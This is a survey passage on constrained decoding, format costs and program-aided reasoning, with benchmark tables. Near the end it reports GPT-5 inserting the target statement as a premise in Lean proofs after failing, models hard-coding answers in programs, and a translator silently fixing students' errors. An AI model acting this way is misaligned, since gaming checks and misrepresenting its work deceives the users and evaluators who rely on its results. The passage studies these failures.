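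Researchers disagree about how often required formats lower accuracy. The distortion is small when the model would nearly always write valid text anyway, because masking then removes little.

The simplest way to get the true distribution is rejection sampling, in which the model writes freely and the software discards invalid outputs. In the two-token example, 36.6% of attempts are valid, so a valid string takes fewer than three attempts on average. With real grammars, valid outputs can be much rarer. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Llama 3.1 8B wrote test files for the database program SQLite, only 2 of 500 satisfied the grammar.

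### Learning from earlier samples

To sample correctly from left to right, the software would need to know the probability c that the model, left to itself, will complete the current text to a valid string. Park and colleagues call this expected future grammaticality. The correct weight for a next token t is then

P(t | y) × c(yt),

where yt is the text with t added. In the example, c is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B, which gives weights of 0.006 and 0.36. Masking amounts to setting c to 1 wherever it is above zero.

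Computing c exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is usually impossible. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts from ordinary masking and improves its estimates of c with every sample. Suppose the first sample is Ax. The model gave 99% of the probability after A to invalid tokens, so ASAp lowers its estimate of c for A from 1 to 0.01. On the next run, the weights are 0.006 for A and 0.4 for B, and A comes up only 1.5% of the time. Once ASAp has also sampled By, it has the exact distribution.

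But if the first sample is By, the estimate for B falls to 0.9 while the estimate for A stays at 1, so the probability of A rises from 60% to 62.5%. Park and colleagues proved that ASAp always reaches the right distribution in the end, but it can move away from that distribution first.

The results were mixed. Park and colleagues sampled 2,000 small programs per problem from Mistral 7B under a grammar. On one problem about combining names, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs and masking produced only 12. On another, turning "Nancy FreeHafer" into "N.F.", ASAp produced 69 and masking produced 363. ASAp converged slowly on that problem, and masking was biased towards the most likely program. Across the string problems that both methods could solve, ASAp's samples were correct 73% less often than masking's, while on problems about binary numbers they were correct 38% more often.

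On the SQLite grammar, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that 100 samples from ASAp were further from the true distribution than samples from plain masking. Their own method keeps a complete valid string and tries to improve it:

1. The model writes a first string under masking.
2. The software cuts the string at a random point, and the model writes a new ending, again under masking.
3. The software compares the old string w with the new string w′, and accepts the new one with probability min{1, P(w′) q(w | w′) / (P(w) q(w′ | w))}.
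4. It repeats the last two steps a fixed number of times.

Here P is the model's original probability, without masking, and q is the chance of proposing one string when the other is the current one. If the software always restarts from the beginning, the ratio for replacing Ax with By is (0.36 × 0.6) / (0.006 × 0.4) = 90, so it always accepts the change. The ratio for replacing By with Ax is 1/90, so it accepts that change about 1% of the time. Every string it produces is valid, and each round brings the distribution closer to the true one.

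This matters most when someone needs many varied outputs. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues used their samples to start fuzzers, programs that search for bugs by feeding software unusual inputs. These fuzzers reached more of the tested code than fuzzers started from masked or ASAp samples.

### Running several drafts side by side

Sequential Monte Carlo, or SMC, corrects the distribution during generation by working on several drafts at once. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, used ten drafts in their main experiments. Each draft has a weight, which starts at 1, and the software repeats three steps:

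1. It extends every draft by one token under masking.
2. It multiplies the draft's weight by the total probability that the model gave to all permitted tokens at that point.
3. When a few drafts hold most of the weight, it draws a new set of ten, in which heavy drafts tend to appear several times and light ones disappear.

In the two-token example, about six drafts would begin with A and four with B. At the second token, the permitted share is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. The six A drafts then have a total weight of 0.06 and the four B drafts have a total weight of 3.6, so Ax holds 1.6% of the weight, which is the correct share.

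The second step can also include checks that would be too slow to run on every token in the vocabulary. Loula and colleagues ran unfinished Python programs on a test case to see whether they crashed, and checked whether the columns in a database query belonged to the right tables. The results table shows percentages, except for molecules, where it shows a drug-likeness score out of 100. All tasks used Llama models. Those for data science had 70 billion parameters, and the rest had 8 billion.

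| Method | Stating a robot's goal | Molecules | Data science | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 6.3 | 13.2 | 21.3 | 53.1 |
| Masking | 8.6 | 18.9 | – | 55.9 |
| Masking, weights corrected at the end | 8.3 | 22.8 | – | 59.7 |
| SMC with extra checks | 41.9 | 57.7 | 40.7 | 62.0 |

The data science task used no grammar because the model already wrote grammatical Python. On the other three tasks, plain masking did better than no masking, so the distortion didn't outweigh the benefit of valid output. Correcting the weights added 3.8 points for database queries and nothing for goals. Most of the large gains came from the extra checks, which supplied information about meaning that the grammar lacked. Masking does bias the output, but on these tasks the bias was a smaller problem than the missing information.

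SMC also has drawbacks. Princis (2025) notes in *TreeCoder* that it runs well in parallel on graphics processors but needs more memory. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* that a few drafts can end up with almost all the weight, and that copying them leaves little variety. SMC also needs a check that works on unfinished text. Checking for a crash in a program is easy, but checking for a quality such as politeness is hard because it may depend on the whole message.

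### Training the model under the grammar

All these remedies add computation to every request. Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, moved the extra work into training. For each input, the model writes three outputs under masking, and beam search, which keeps the most promising partial texts at each step, adds a fourth. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each output in two ways:

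- The direct score is high if the output is probable given the input.
- The reverse score is high if the copy could reconstruct the input from the output.

Training makes an output more probable if its combined score is higher than the average of the other three. This doesn't require anyone to supply correct answers. The frozen copy scores outputs without masking because masking can change which output scores higher. In the two-token example, Ax would score 0.6 and By 0.4 with masked probabilities, but with the original probabilities Ax scores 0.006 and By scores 0.36.

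Tuccio and colleagues tested Llama models on translating English into glosses (written labels for signs), sorting research abstracts by field, and finding names in news text. Scores are out of 100, and "greedy" means masking with greedy decoding.

| Model and method | Glosses | Abstracts | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, greedy | 34.2 | 38.4 | 43.5 |
| 1B, beam search | 39.0 | 38.5 | 59.0 |
| 1B, GrammarRL | 57.0 | 39.4 | 57.8 |
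| 8B, greedy | 61.1 | 47.8 | 75.2 |
| 8B, beam search | 63.2 | 51.2 | 85.7 |
| 8B, GrammarRL | 75.4 | 56.0 | 78.7 |

GrammarRL beat greedy masking in every case, by an average of 9.8 points over three model sizes, and runs just as fast after training. Beam search was still better than GrammarRL at finding names. In a separate comparison on the 1B model, SMC with ten drafts scored 57.8 on names, about the same as GrammarRL, but only 23.6 on glosses, well below greedy masking. So the gains Loula and colleagues measured don't extend to every task, and may depend on how informative the extra checks are.

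The experiment also casts some doubt on whether the true conditional distribution is the right goal. Training on the direct score alone, which rewards outputs that the original model finds probable, lowered the 1B model's score on abstracts from 38.4 to 28.8. A probable output can be generic and leave out most of the input. Training on the reverse score alone lowered the 8B model's score on names from 75.2 to 59.7. Only training on both scores together improved on greedy masking in every case.

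GrammarRL requires retraining the model for each new grammar, so it doesn't suit grammar prompting, where the grammar changes with every request.

### Robot plans that run but achieve nothing

The gap between valid and useful output is especially wide in a test of household robot plans. *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had Llama 3 8B write plans for tasks in the VirtualHome simulator, such as putting dishes in a dishwasher. Without masking, 23.6% of the model's plans ran to the end, and it reached the goal in 21.3% of tasks. Masking every token that broke the plan format raised the share of plans that ran to the end to 97.3%, but the share that reached the goal fell to 1.4%. With masking, the model tended to write the shortest well-formed plans, which ran without error but did nothing useful.

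Meta-Ctrl adds a second set of rules, which applies to whole actions instead of tokens. For example, the robot can put an object in a dishwasher only if it is holding the object and the door is open. On its own, the model tried to load a closed dishwasher, but Meta-Ctrl made it write `OPEN(dishwasher)` first. Other rules track whether the plan has reached its goal, so the model can't stop early.

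Combining format and action rules in a single token-level machine would take about 107 terabytes of memory for a typical task. Meta-Ctrl keeps them separate and needs 1.6 gigabytes. It also multiplies each token's probability by an estimate of the chance that the rest of the plan will satisfy the rules. The estimate comes from a much simpler statistical model and plays the same role as c in grammar-aligned decoding. Scribner and colleagues have since shown how to compute such estimates efficiently for the nested grammars of most programming languages.

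The next table compares the methods on VirtualHome and on a second simulator, BEHAVIOR. All figures are percentages of tasks.

| Method | VirtualHome: reached goal | VirtualHome: ran to the end | BEHAVIOR: reached goal | BEHAVIOR: ran to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B alone | 21.3 | 23.6 | 10 | 16 |
| Format masking only | 1.4 | 97.3 | 12 | 20 |
| Masking with format and action rules | 81.7 | 87.5 | 33 | 85 |
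| Meta-Ctrl, with lookahead | 90.4 | 97.7 | 34 | 89 |
| Search through the action rules, no language model | 83.8 | 93.1 | 31 | 77 |

Format masking also caused a collapse on a second VirtualHome task, which asked for intermediate goals instead of actions. Success there fell from 48.8% to zero. There was no collapse on BEHAVIOR, so the 1.4% result does not hold in every setting.

The last row shows that much of the success comes from the rules. A program that searched through them without a language model reached the goal in 83.8% of VirtualHome tasks, and the language model with lookahead added 6.6 points. Results therefore depend heavily on what the rules contain. The prompts had enough detail to encode 82% of the conditions that actions depend on in VirtualHome, but only 24% in BEHAVIOR. Yidou-Weng and colleagues filled the gap in BEHAVIOR with a public catalogue of objects and a few general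 rules. Nearly nine in ten BEHAVIOR plans then ran to the end, but only about a third reached the goal.

Rules can also be too strict. The rules for BEHAVIOR rejected 17% of the benchmark's own reference plans. When the rules made a task impossible, Meta-Ctrl enforced only the format.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues ran three tasks 20 times each on a real robot arm. All 60 of Meta-Ctrl's plans were valid, compared with 3 of 60 from the unaided model, and the arm completed 51 of them. The other nine failed because of the camera or the gripper. Meta-Ctrl checks its rules against the robot's estimate of the scene, so if a camera error causes a closed door to be recorded as open, a plan that satisfies every rule can still fail.

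## Whether a required format lowers accuracy

The format cost is the drop in answer quality when a model must use a required format, such as JSON, instead of free text:

format cost = accuracy in free text − accuracy in the required format

Asking for a format in the prompt may change how the model works on the problem, and masking tokens during decoding may then lead it to choose worse ones. The first experiments changed the prompt and the decoder together, so researchers could disagree about which one lowered accuracy.

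### The first measurements and a reply

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models with formats of varying strictness. In the loosest, the model answered in free text and then converted its answer to the required format. In a stricter one, the prompt asked for JSON, XML or YAML. The strictest was JSON mode, a setting that providers offer to make the output valid JSON.

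One GSM8K problem asks what Eliza earns for 45 hours of work if she makes $10 an hour for the first 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate afterward. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the right answer, $460, in free text but not in a required format. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that four of the models solved when the prompt asked for free text, JSON of any kind, or JSON with specified fields.

| Model | Free text | Any JSON | JSON with specified fields |
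|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 |

Syntax errors probably caused most of Claude 3 Haiku's sharp drop in accuracy, since 60% of its JSON answers to GSM8K did not parse. They can't explain the result for GPT-3.5, because nearly all of its answers parsed.

In another task, Last Letter, the model must give the last letters of four names, so the correct answer for "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" is NRDN. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 put the "answer" field before the "reason" field every time, so it answered before doing any reasoning. Wei and colleagues had already found that reasoning written after the answer doesn't help.

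Required formats often did not lower accuracy in classification, and sometimes raised it. Gemini 1.5 Flash was much more accurate at choosing among 49 diseases in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that narrowing the possible answers prevented mistakes in choosing one.

In November 2024, Kurt replied to Tam and colleagues in *Say What You Mean*, written for .txt, a company that works on constrained decoding. Kurt's best evidence was a prompt from their data. Llama 3 8B had scored under 10% on Last Letter in JSON mode, compared with about 70% in free text. But the JSON-mode prompt only told the model to use "the tool", without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing any fields.

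Kurt also questioned the scoring. Tam and colleagues had used Claude 3 Haiku to pick out the final answers. Kurt rescored one set of recorded free-text outputs and got an accuracy of 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with Haiku, and 61% with a more flexible pattern. The strict pattern rejected answers such as "e-S-S-E".

Kurt then reran the tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. On Last Letter, the same JSON prompt scored 73% without masking and 77% with it, a difference of six questions out of 150. Structured output also scored slightly higher on GSM8K (78% against 77%) and on a task about tracking shuffled objects (44% against 41%). Kurt's company has a stake in the result, and the schema helped the model somewhat by requiring exactly four letters.

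Both runs in the Last Letter comparison asked for JSON, so it measures only the effect of masking and can't show whether asking for JSON itself lowers accuracy. Some of Tam and colleagues' evidence also still holds despite the criticism, because GPT-3.5 lost 27 points on GSM8K even when the prompt spelled out the fields. A later test on GPT-4o mini already suggested that masking might not be the main problem. The model scored 94.6% in free text, 87.2% when the prompt asked for a format, and 91.7% when OpenAI's software also enforced a schema.

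### Grammars with no room for reasoning

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) showed that some grammars limit what any language model can compute. For example, if a model is asked whether a network of one-way links contains a route from s to t, and the grammar permits only 0 or 1, the model has to answer with its first token.

Earlier work had shown that a language model with a fixed number of layers can compute in one step only what a circuit of fixed depth can (the class TC⁰). Complexity theorists widely believe that such circuits can't solve the route problem for networks of every size. If so, no language model can solve it under this grammar, however well trained. The same limit applies to every grammar that permits only a finite number of outputs.

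Written reasoning removes the limit because each token can carry out one more step of a longer computation. Banerjee and colleagues proved that a grammar of the following form is enough:

```
output ::= reasoning answer
```

The answer must still follow the original grammar, but the model can first write as many steps as it needs. The limit therefore comes from the lack of room to reason, and a model that answered in one token without any masking would face it too. The proof also does not cover grammars with infinitely many outputs, such as a JSON schema that starts with a free-text field of any length.

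Banerjee and colleagues' method, CRANE, lets the model reason freely, turns masking on when the model writes `<<`, and turns it off after `>>`. They tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of word problems with variables in place of numbers, so that each answer is a formula. The table gives the percentage correct for four of the nine models.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, masked | Free reasoning | CRANE |
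|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27 | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 26 | 30 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12 | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 42 | 42 | 42 | 45 |

Across all nine models, masking a direct answer changed accuracy by −1 to +5 points, so masking did almost no harm here. Free reasoning was up to 8 points more accurate than masked direct answers. CRANE was more accurate still, partly because most models wrote fewer malformed formulas with it.

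In a second test, three models translated statements into formal logic. The grammar already let them reason in comments, and all three scored higher with ordinary masking than with free reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 39.4% with masking and 32.0% without it.

### Separating the prompt from the decoder

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, designed an experiment to measure the two possible causes separately. For each question, they compared three conditions:

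1. The prompt asks only for an answer, and the model writes free text.
2. The prompt asks for a format, and nothing enforces it.
3. The prompt is the same as in the second condition, and masking enforces the format.

Asking for the format causes the drop in accuracy from 1 to 2, and masking causes any further drop from 2 to 3. Lee and colleagues tested six open models (3 to 32 billion parameters) and four commercial models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The reasoning tasks were competition mathematics (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic).

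The tests of open models covered 72 combinations of model, task and format. The required format had a statistically significant effect in 39 of them, and in 36 of those the effect appeared even when the prompt only asked for the format. Masking contributed to the effect in 15 combinations and was the only cause in 3. On average, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and masking lowered it by another 1.6.

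Masking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. Accuracy fell from 61.5% in free text to 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% with masking. A right answer counted even if its format was wrong, so broken syntax doesn't explain the loss.

Writing better prompts, as Kurt advised, didn't remove the loss of accuracy either. When Lee and colleagues put the grammar, worked examples or both in the prompt, most of the loss remained. A more likely explanation is that the format changes how much the model writes. About 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the free-text ones, and the model was most likely to go from a right answer to a wrong one when the formatted answer was much shorter or much longer.

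The scoring method also affected the measured loss in accuracy. On MATH-500, the average loss was 10.1 points when a program extracted answers by fixed rules, but 6.6 points when a language model judged whether the answers were mathematically equivalent. The figures differed because the program missed correct answers surrounded by markup.

Having to write in LaTeX also lowered five models' writing scores by 4.8 to 15.7 points, as rated by another model. The scores stayed lower after the researchers removed the markup, so the look of LaTeX doesn't fully explain the drop.

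Among the commercial models, the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points on the reasoning tasks when asked for a format. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost almost nothing in any format and gained 1.2 to 2.5 points on average. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether training or scale caused the difference. The three newer models are all smaller, cheaper ones, and stronger models have come out since.

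GPT-5.4 nano lost accuracy only when the software enforced a grammar other than JSON. On MATH-500, enforcing XML lowered its score by 59 points and enforcing LaTeX lowered it by 29, while enforcing JSON did not lower it. The model would write a filler answer such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of a calculation. The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same XML prompt and grammar. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained GPT-5.4 nano on enforced JSON but not on other formats.

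A format can also improve reasoning. When answering in free text, Nemotron 3 Nano often started a logic puzzle by drawing a table and filling it in too early. A JSON field for reasoning made the model work through the clues in order, and its score rose by 8.4 points.

### Conflicting evidence on masking

In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) ran nearly the same three-way comparison on MATH-500 and reached the opposite conclusion. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The fourth column comes from the paper's main results and counts only answers that were also valid JSON.

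| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON requested, correct and valid | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.2 | 50.3 | 30.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 40.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 27.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.0 | 47.6 |

Asking for JSON lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 points, while enforcing it with masking lowered accuracy by a further 9 to 28. Reddy and colleagues therefore blame masking. But judging by the fourth column, many of the right answers given without masking appear not to have been valid JSON. If the prompts in the two tests were alike, the models kept their accuracy partly by breaking the format. A user whose software accepts only valid JSON would have lost almost nothing by turning masking on.

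This can't be the whole explanation, because Lee and colleagues also counted right answers in broken formats and found that masking had a much smaller effect on average. Some of the individual effects were larger. For SmolLM3 3B on MATH-500, requiring JSON lowered accuracy by 11.9 points without masking and 22.8 points with it. The two papers also tested different models and used different schemas. Masking can greatly reduce accuracy for some small models, but there is no good estimate of how common that is.

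### When masking can't lower accuracy

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, divide constraints into three types:

- Format constraints fix the form of the output, such as a JSON object with an "answer" field.
- Validity constraints also rule out impossible answers, for example by requiring four letters or a whole number from 0 to 999.
- Reasoning constraints restrict the reasoning itself, for example by forcing it to open with a certain phrase.

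They then prove that masking the answer can't make the right answer less likely, under certain assumptions. Let x be the prompt, R the reasoning already written, and Y* the right answer, which is T tokens long. Let Zₜ be the total probability that the model gives to all permitted tokens at step t on the way to Y*. Masking divides by Zₜ at each step, so

P_mask(Y* | x, R) = P(Y* | x, R) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

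Each Zₜ is at most 1, so masking either raises the probability of Y* or leaves it unchanged. The probability rises if masking removes any token that could have been picked at some step in generating Y*.

The proof assumes that the prompt and the reasoning are the same with and without masking, and that the constraint permits the right answer.

The result is consistent with the earlier example, in which masking distorted the odds between Ax and By. Suppose By is the right answer. Masking raises its probability from 36% to 40%, as the proof requires, but raises the probability of the wrong answer, Ax, far more. Masking is therefore slightly better than accepting the model's first attempt but much worse than rejection sampling, which would give By about 98% of the time.

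The assumptions also rule out many of the disputed cases. If masking starts at the first token of a JSON object that contains the reasoning, it can change the reasoning, and Nguyen and colleagues agree that accuracy may then rise or fall. The second assumption can fail in small ways. For example, some models wrap correct JSON in code fences. If the scorer accepts such an answer but the grammar requires the output to start with a brace, masking blocks an output that would have counted as correct.

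Nguyen and colleagues tested ten open models on GSM8K, Last Letter and harder tasks. On GSM8K and Last Letter, format and validity constraints together never lowered a model's average score when the prompt stayed the same. Some of the gains came only from correcting syntax. For example, Gemma 2 9B scored zero on GSM8K when it wrote JSON without masking, because almost none of its answers parsed, and 86.7% with masking.

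Validity constraints helped more consistently than format constraints. Llama 3 8B scored 53.6% on Last Letter after reasoning freely, both without masking and with only the format enforced. Requiring exactly four letters raised the score to 71.0%. Once, the model had listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya", and the constraint made it write "oyaa". Such constraints only work if the user knows something about the answer in advance.

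Stricter schemas don't always help. When Reddy and colleagues required whole-number answers on GSM8K, Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy fell from 49.4% to 45.9%. GSM8K's answers are whole numbers, so by the proof, this requirement shouldn't lower accuracy if the prompt and reasoning stay the same. Something else probably changed as well.

Forcing the reasoning to open with "Let's think step by step" usually raised scores, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score by 6.6 points on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition. A reasoning constraint that reliably helps is hard to write without knowing what good reasoning looks like for a given problem.

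### Reasoning first, formatting second

Every remedy supported by good evidence lets the model work on the problem before the strict format begins. The simplest uses two calls, one to answer in free text and one to convert the answer to the required format. Tam and colleagues found that this nearly matched the accuracy of free text for most models. Lee and colleagues found that it beat formatting in a single pass in 42 of 72 comparisons and did worse in 2.

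Turning on the models' built-in thinking, a hidden passage of reasoning before the visible answer, improved results in 43 of the 72 comparisons, by more on average, but worsened them in 11. It did not remove the drop in performance that LaTeX caused in writing tasks, whereas the two-call method removed part of it.

Reddy and colleagues' version, draft-conditioned constrained decoding, also starts with a free draft. The model, or a smaller one, then writes the final output under masking with the draft in its context. They explain the benefit through the probability α that the model gives to permitted tokens at each step. The distortion from masking is the average over outputs of

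log(1/α₁) + log(1/α₂) + … + log(1/α_T).

A model that would naturally begin with "Ok" gives little probability to an opening brace, so forcing the brace adds a lot of distortion. When the context already includes a finished draft, the brace is more likely and the distortion is smaller. For Qwen2.5 7B, the average α rose from 0.80 to 0.92.

In their example, the model must solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x. Under ordinary masking it answered 27, the value of 2x − 1, and with a draft it correctly answered 14. But the schema had only an answer field, so the draft also gave the model its only chance to reason. The example therefore doesn't establish whether the correct answer came from that chance to reason or from some other effect of the draft.

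In the main experiments, the schemas for numerical problems did have a field for steps, and drafting still helped. On GSM8K, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 1.5B from 49.4% to 73.9% and that of the 14B model from 86.4% to 95.2%. Part of the gain may come from generating more text. When both methods were limited to 600 tokens on MATH-500, drafting's lead with the 1.5B model shrank from 23 points to 3.

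Converting a finished draft answer into the required format is easier than solving the problem, but small models still make mistakes at it. When the draft was correct, the formatted answer was also correct 73% to 84% of the time, depending on the model. When the draft was wrong, the second step corrected it at most 3.3% of the time. Qwen2.5 7B got 71.4% of MATH-500 right in its drafts but only 52.8% in its final output.

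The whole process can also fit into one call, as in CRANE and the method that Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) proposed in January. In the January method, the model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token that turns masking on. In their October paper, they compared this method with reasoning inside JSON and with using two calls. The table gives GSM8K scores for four models, with format and validity constraints on in every case.

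| Model | Reasoning inside JSON | Free reasoning, then JSON, one call | Free reasoning, then JSON, two calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71.8 | 77.8 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.4 | 75.8 | 74.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 77.1 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.9 | 93.9 | 92.6 |

The one-call method ranked first or tied for first on GSM8K for each of the nine models tested. It added fewer than 15 tokens, while the two-call method nearly doubled the total. In one result from Reddy and colleagues, however, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 63.2% to 51.2% when masking began only at the answer, but was 62.6% when a second model did the formatting.

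### What to change first

A user who suspects that a required format is lowering accuracy should first make sure the model reasons before it gives its answer in that format. In a single JSON object, that means putting the reasoning field before the answer field and checking that the output keeps this order. If the software allows it, the model should reason in free text and use JSON only for the answer. Masking can usually stay on for that part, as long as the schema permits every answer the user would accept. If accuracy is still low, running the same prompt with masking off will show whether masking is the cause, provided the scoring treats broken formats the same way in both runs.

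## Reasoning written as a program and run by an interpreter

A model that reasons in free text and switches to a strict format at the end still works out the answer itself. It can instead write its reasoning as a program and leave the computing to an interpreter, which runs the program line by line, or to a solver, which looks for an answer that satisfies a set of formal statements.

Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, use this kind of problem: Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, so how much money is left? In slightly shortened form, the program is:

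```
money = 23
bagels = 5
price = 3
spent = bagels * price
answer = money - spent
```

A Python interpreter returns 8. If we change the third line to `price = 4` but leave the question as it is, the interpreter computes 5 × 4 = 20 and 23 − 20 = 3, and returns 3. It can't return 8, because it never receives the question. A language model finishing the same problem would have both the $3 from the question and the 4 from the program in its input, and could use either.

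Editing the program does not always change the answer. For example, swapping the 5 and the 3 makes the program describe Olivia's shopping incorrectly, but it still returns 8.

### The early systems

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) describes a system with two stages. In the first, called translation, a language model splits the question into subquestions, writes each one as an English comment and answers it in code. Each comment also notes which earlier subquestions it depends on and which words of the request support it. If a parking lot has 3 cars and 2 more arrive, the subquestions are how many cars there were at the start, how many arrived and how many there are now, and the last depends on the other two. In the second stage, a solver runs the code and ignores the comments. Nothing in the main experiments forced the comments to match the code,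 so a user who reads only the English may see a description of a different computation from the one the solver ran.

The formal language depends on the task. Robot tasks use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard language for planning problems, and some factual questions use Datalog, a logic programming language. The table shows accuracy in percent with Codex. In the last column, the model generated the program and then the answer, with no solver.

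| Task | Formal language | Chain of thought | Program and solver | Program, no solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | Python | 63.3 | 72.3 | 21.5 |
| Working out dates | Python | 59.9 | 81.6 | 58.7 |
| Family relationships | Relation rules | 48.5 | 58.9 | 39.5 |
| Robot tasks | PDDL | 86.4 | 89.3 | 92.2 |
| Factual questions (StrategyQA) | Datalog | 72.5 | 63.0 | – |

On GSM8K, Codex got 19.6% of problems right with no reasoning, and about two points more when it wrote a program and then had to work out the result without running it. Nearly all of the benefit came from running the program with a solver. The solver made no such difference on the robot tasks, probably because each action in the answer corresponds to one line of the program, which leaves little to compute.

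Gao and colleagues measured a similar gain on GSM8K, from 65.6% with a chain of thought to 72.0% with a program. When they replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits, accuracy fell to 61.2% with programs and 23.1% with chains of thought. In 16 of the 25 cases they inspected, the chain for the large numbers was nearly identical to the chain for the small ones, so the model had mostly understood the problem and failed at the arithmetic. Models are far better at arithmetic now, so the accuracy gains matter less.

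*Structured, flexible, and robust* (Collins, Wong and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier, related system called parse-and-solve. Codex translated goals for stacking household objects into PDDL, and a planner searched for the moves. A language model that wrote plans itself, without a planner, solved none of the problems with the most constraints. However, that model was GPT-Neo, not Codex, so the planner wasn't the only difference. The parse-and-solve system also succeeded less often as the goals became more complicated, and Collins and colleagues suspected that the translation step generalised poorly.

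### Where the direct route stays open

The interpreter closes the direct route at the last step. The route stays open while the model writes the program, because the model has the whole request and can do any amount of reasoning that never appears in the code. Lyu and colleagues describe this stage as "still opaque". With Olivia's bagels, it could go wrong in several ways:

- The model mistranslates the request and writes `spent = price`, as if $3 paid for all five bagels. The answer is 20.
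- The question mentions a $2 discount, and the model leaves it out. The answer is 8 when it should be 10.
- The model works out the answer without the program and writes `answer = 8`. The answer is correct, but editing the price no longer changes it.

The interpreter runs each of these programs without raising an error. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that mistakes in formulating the problem go unchecked.

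Models do sometimes write programs that return a result without computing it. Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow (2025), in *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics*, sorted the programs that five older models wrote for school math problems. About 16% of StarCoder2's programs were of this kind. The researchers also count programs that try every possible answer as poorly grounded, for a total of between 7% and 43% depending on the model. But a brute-force search is fine for control, since its result still depends on the code.

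A hard-coded answer is harder to spot when a model alternates between prose and code. Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, describe models that derive the answer in prose and run code only to confirm it, or that make an arithmetic mistake in prose and copy the wrong number into the next piece of code. They retrained a 4-billion-parameter model to write one short plan and do everything after it in code. The retrained model took 99.2% of its final answers from interpreter output and averaged 78.1% on five mathematics competitions, against 73.8% for a comparable model that alternated. The 99.2% is only partly reassuring, because an interpreter will also print a number that the model had already worked out.

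In logic, the equivalent of writing `answer = 8` is assuming the conclusion. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 logic problems into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. When the models wrote the translation and the proof in one pass, the researchers found no systematic cheating, even with prompts meant to encourage it. They then separated the two stages and fixed the translated premises before the model started on the proof. GPT-5 added premises of its own in 107 of 909 runs, and in 59 of the 105 cases they analysed, the added premise was the statement it had to prove. It tended to do this after legitimate attempts had failed.

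Comparing the two stages reveals an added premise, but not one that was wrong from the start. Most of DeepSeek-R1's errors were of the latter kind. In one single-pass run, it changed "a design by Max" to a design that Max adores, and a second model acting as judge missed the change.

A model can also translate what the user should have written instead of what they wrote. *LeanSide* (2026) translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time, with an instruction to preserve the student's meaning even when it is wrong. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 2% of the correct steps but 18% of the incorrect ones. Often the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, and the model corrected it without flagging the change. This is a serious error in a program meant to find students' mistakes, because it hides them.

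### How often the translation is wrong

A parser detects a translation that breaks the rules of the formal language, and a planner detects one that has no solution. *Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark for translation into PDDL, also covers translations that pass both checks but describe a different problem from the one intended.

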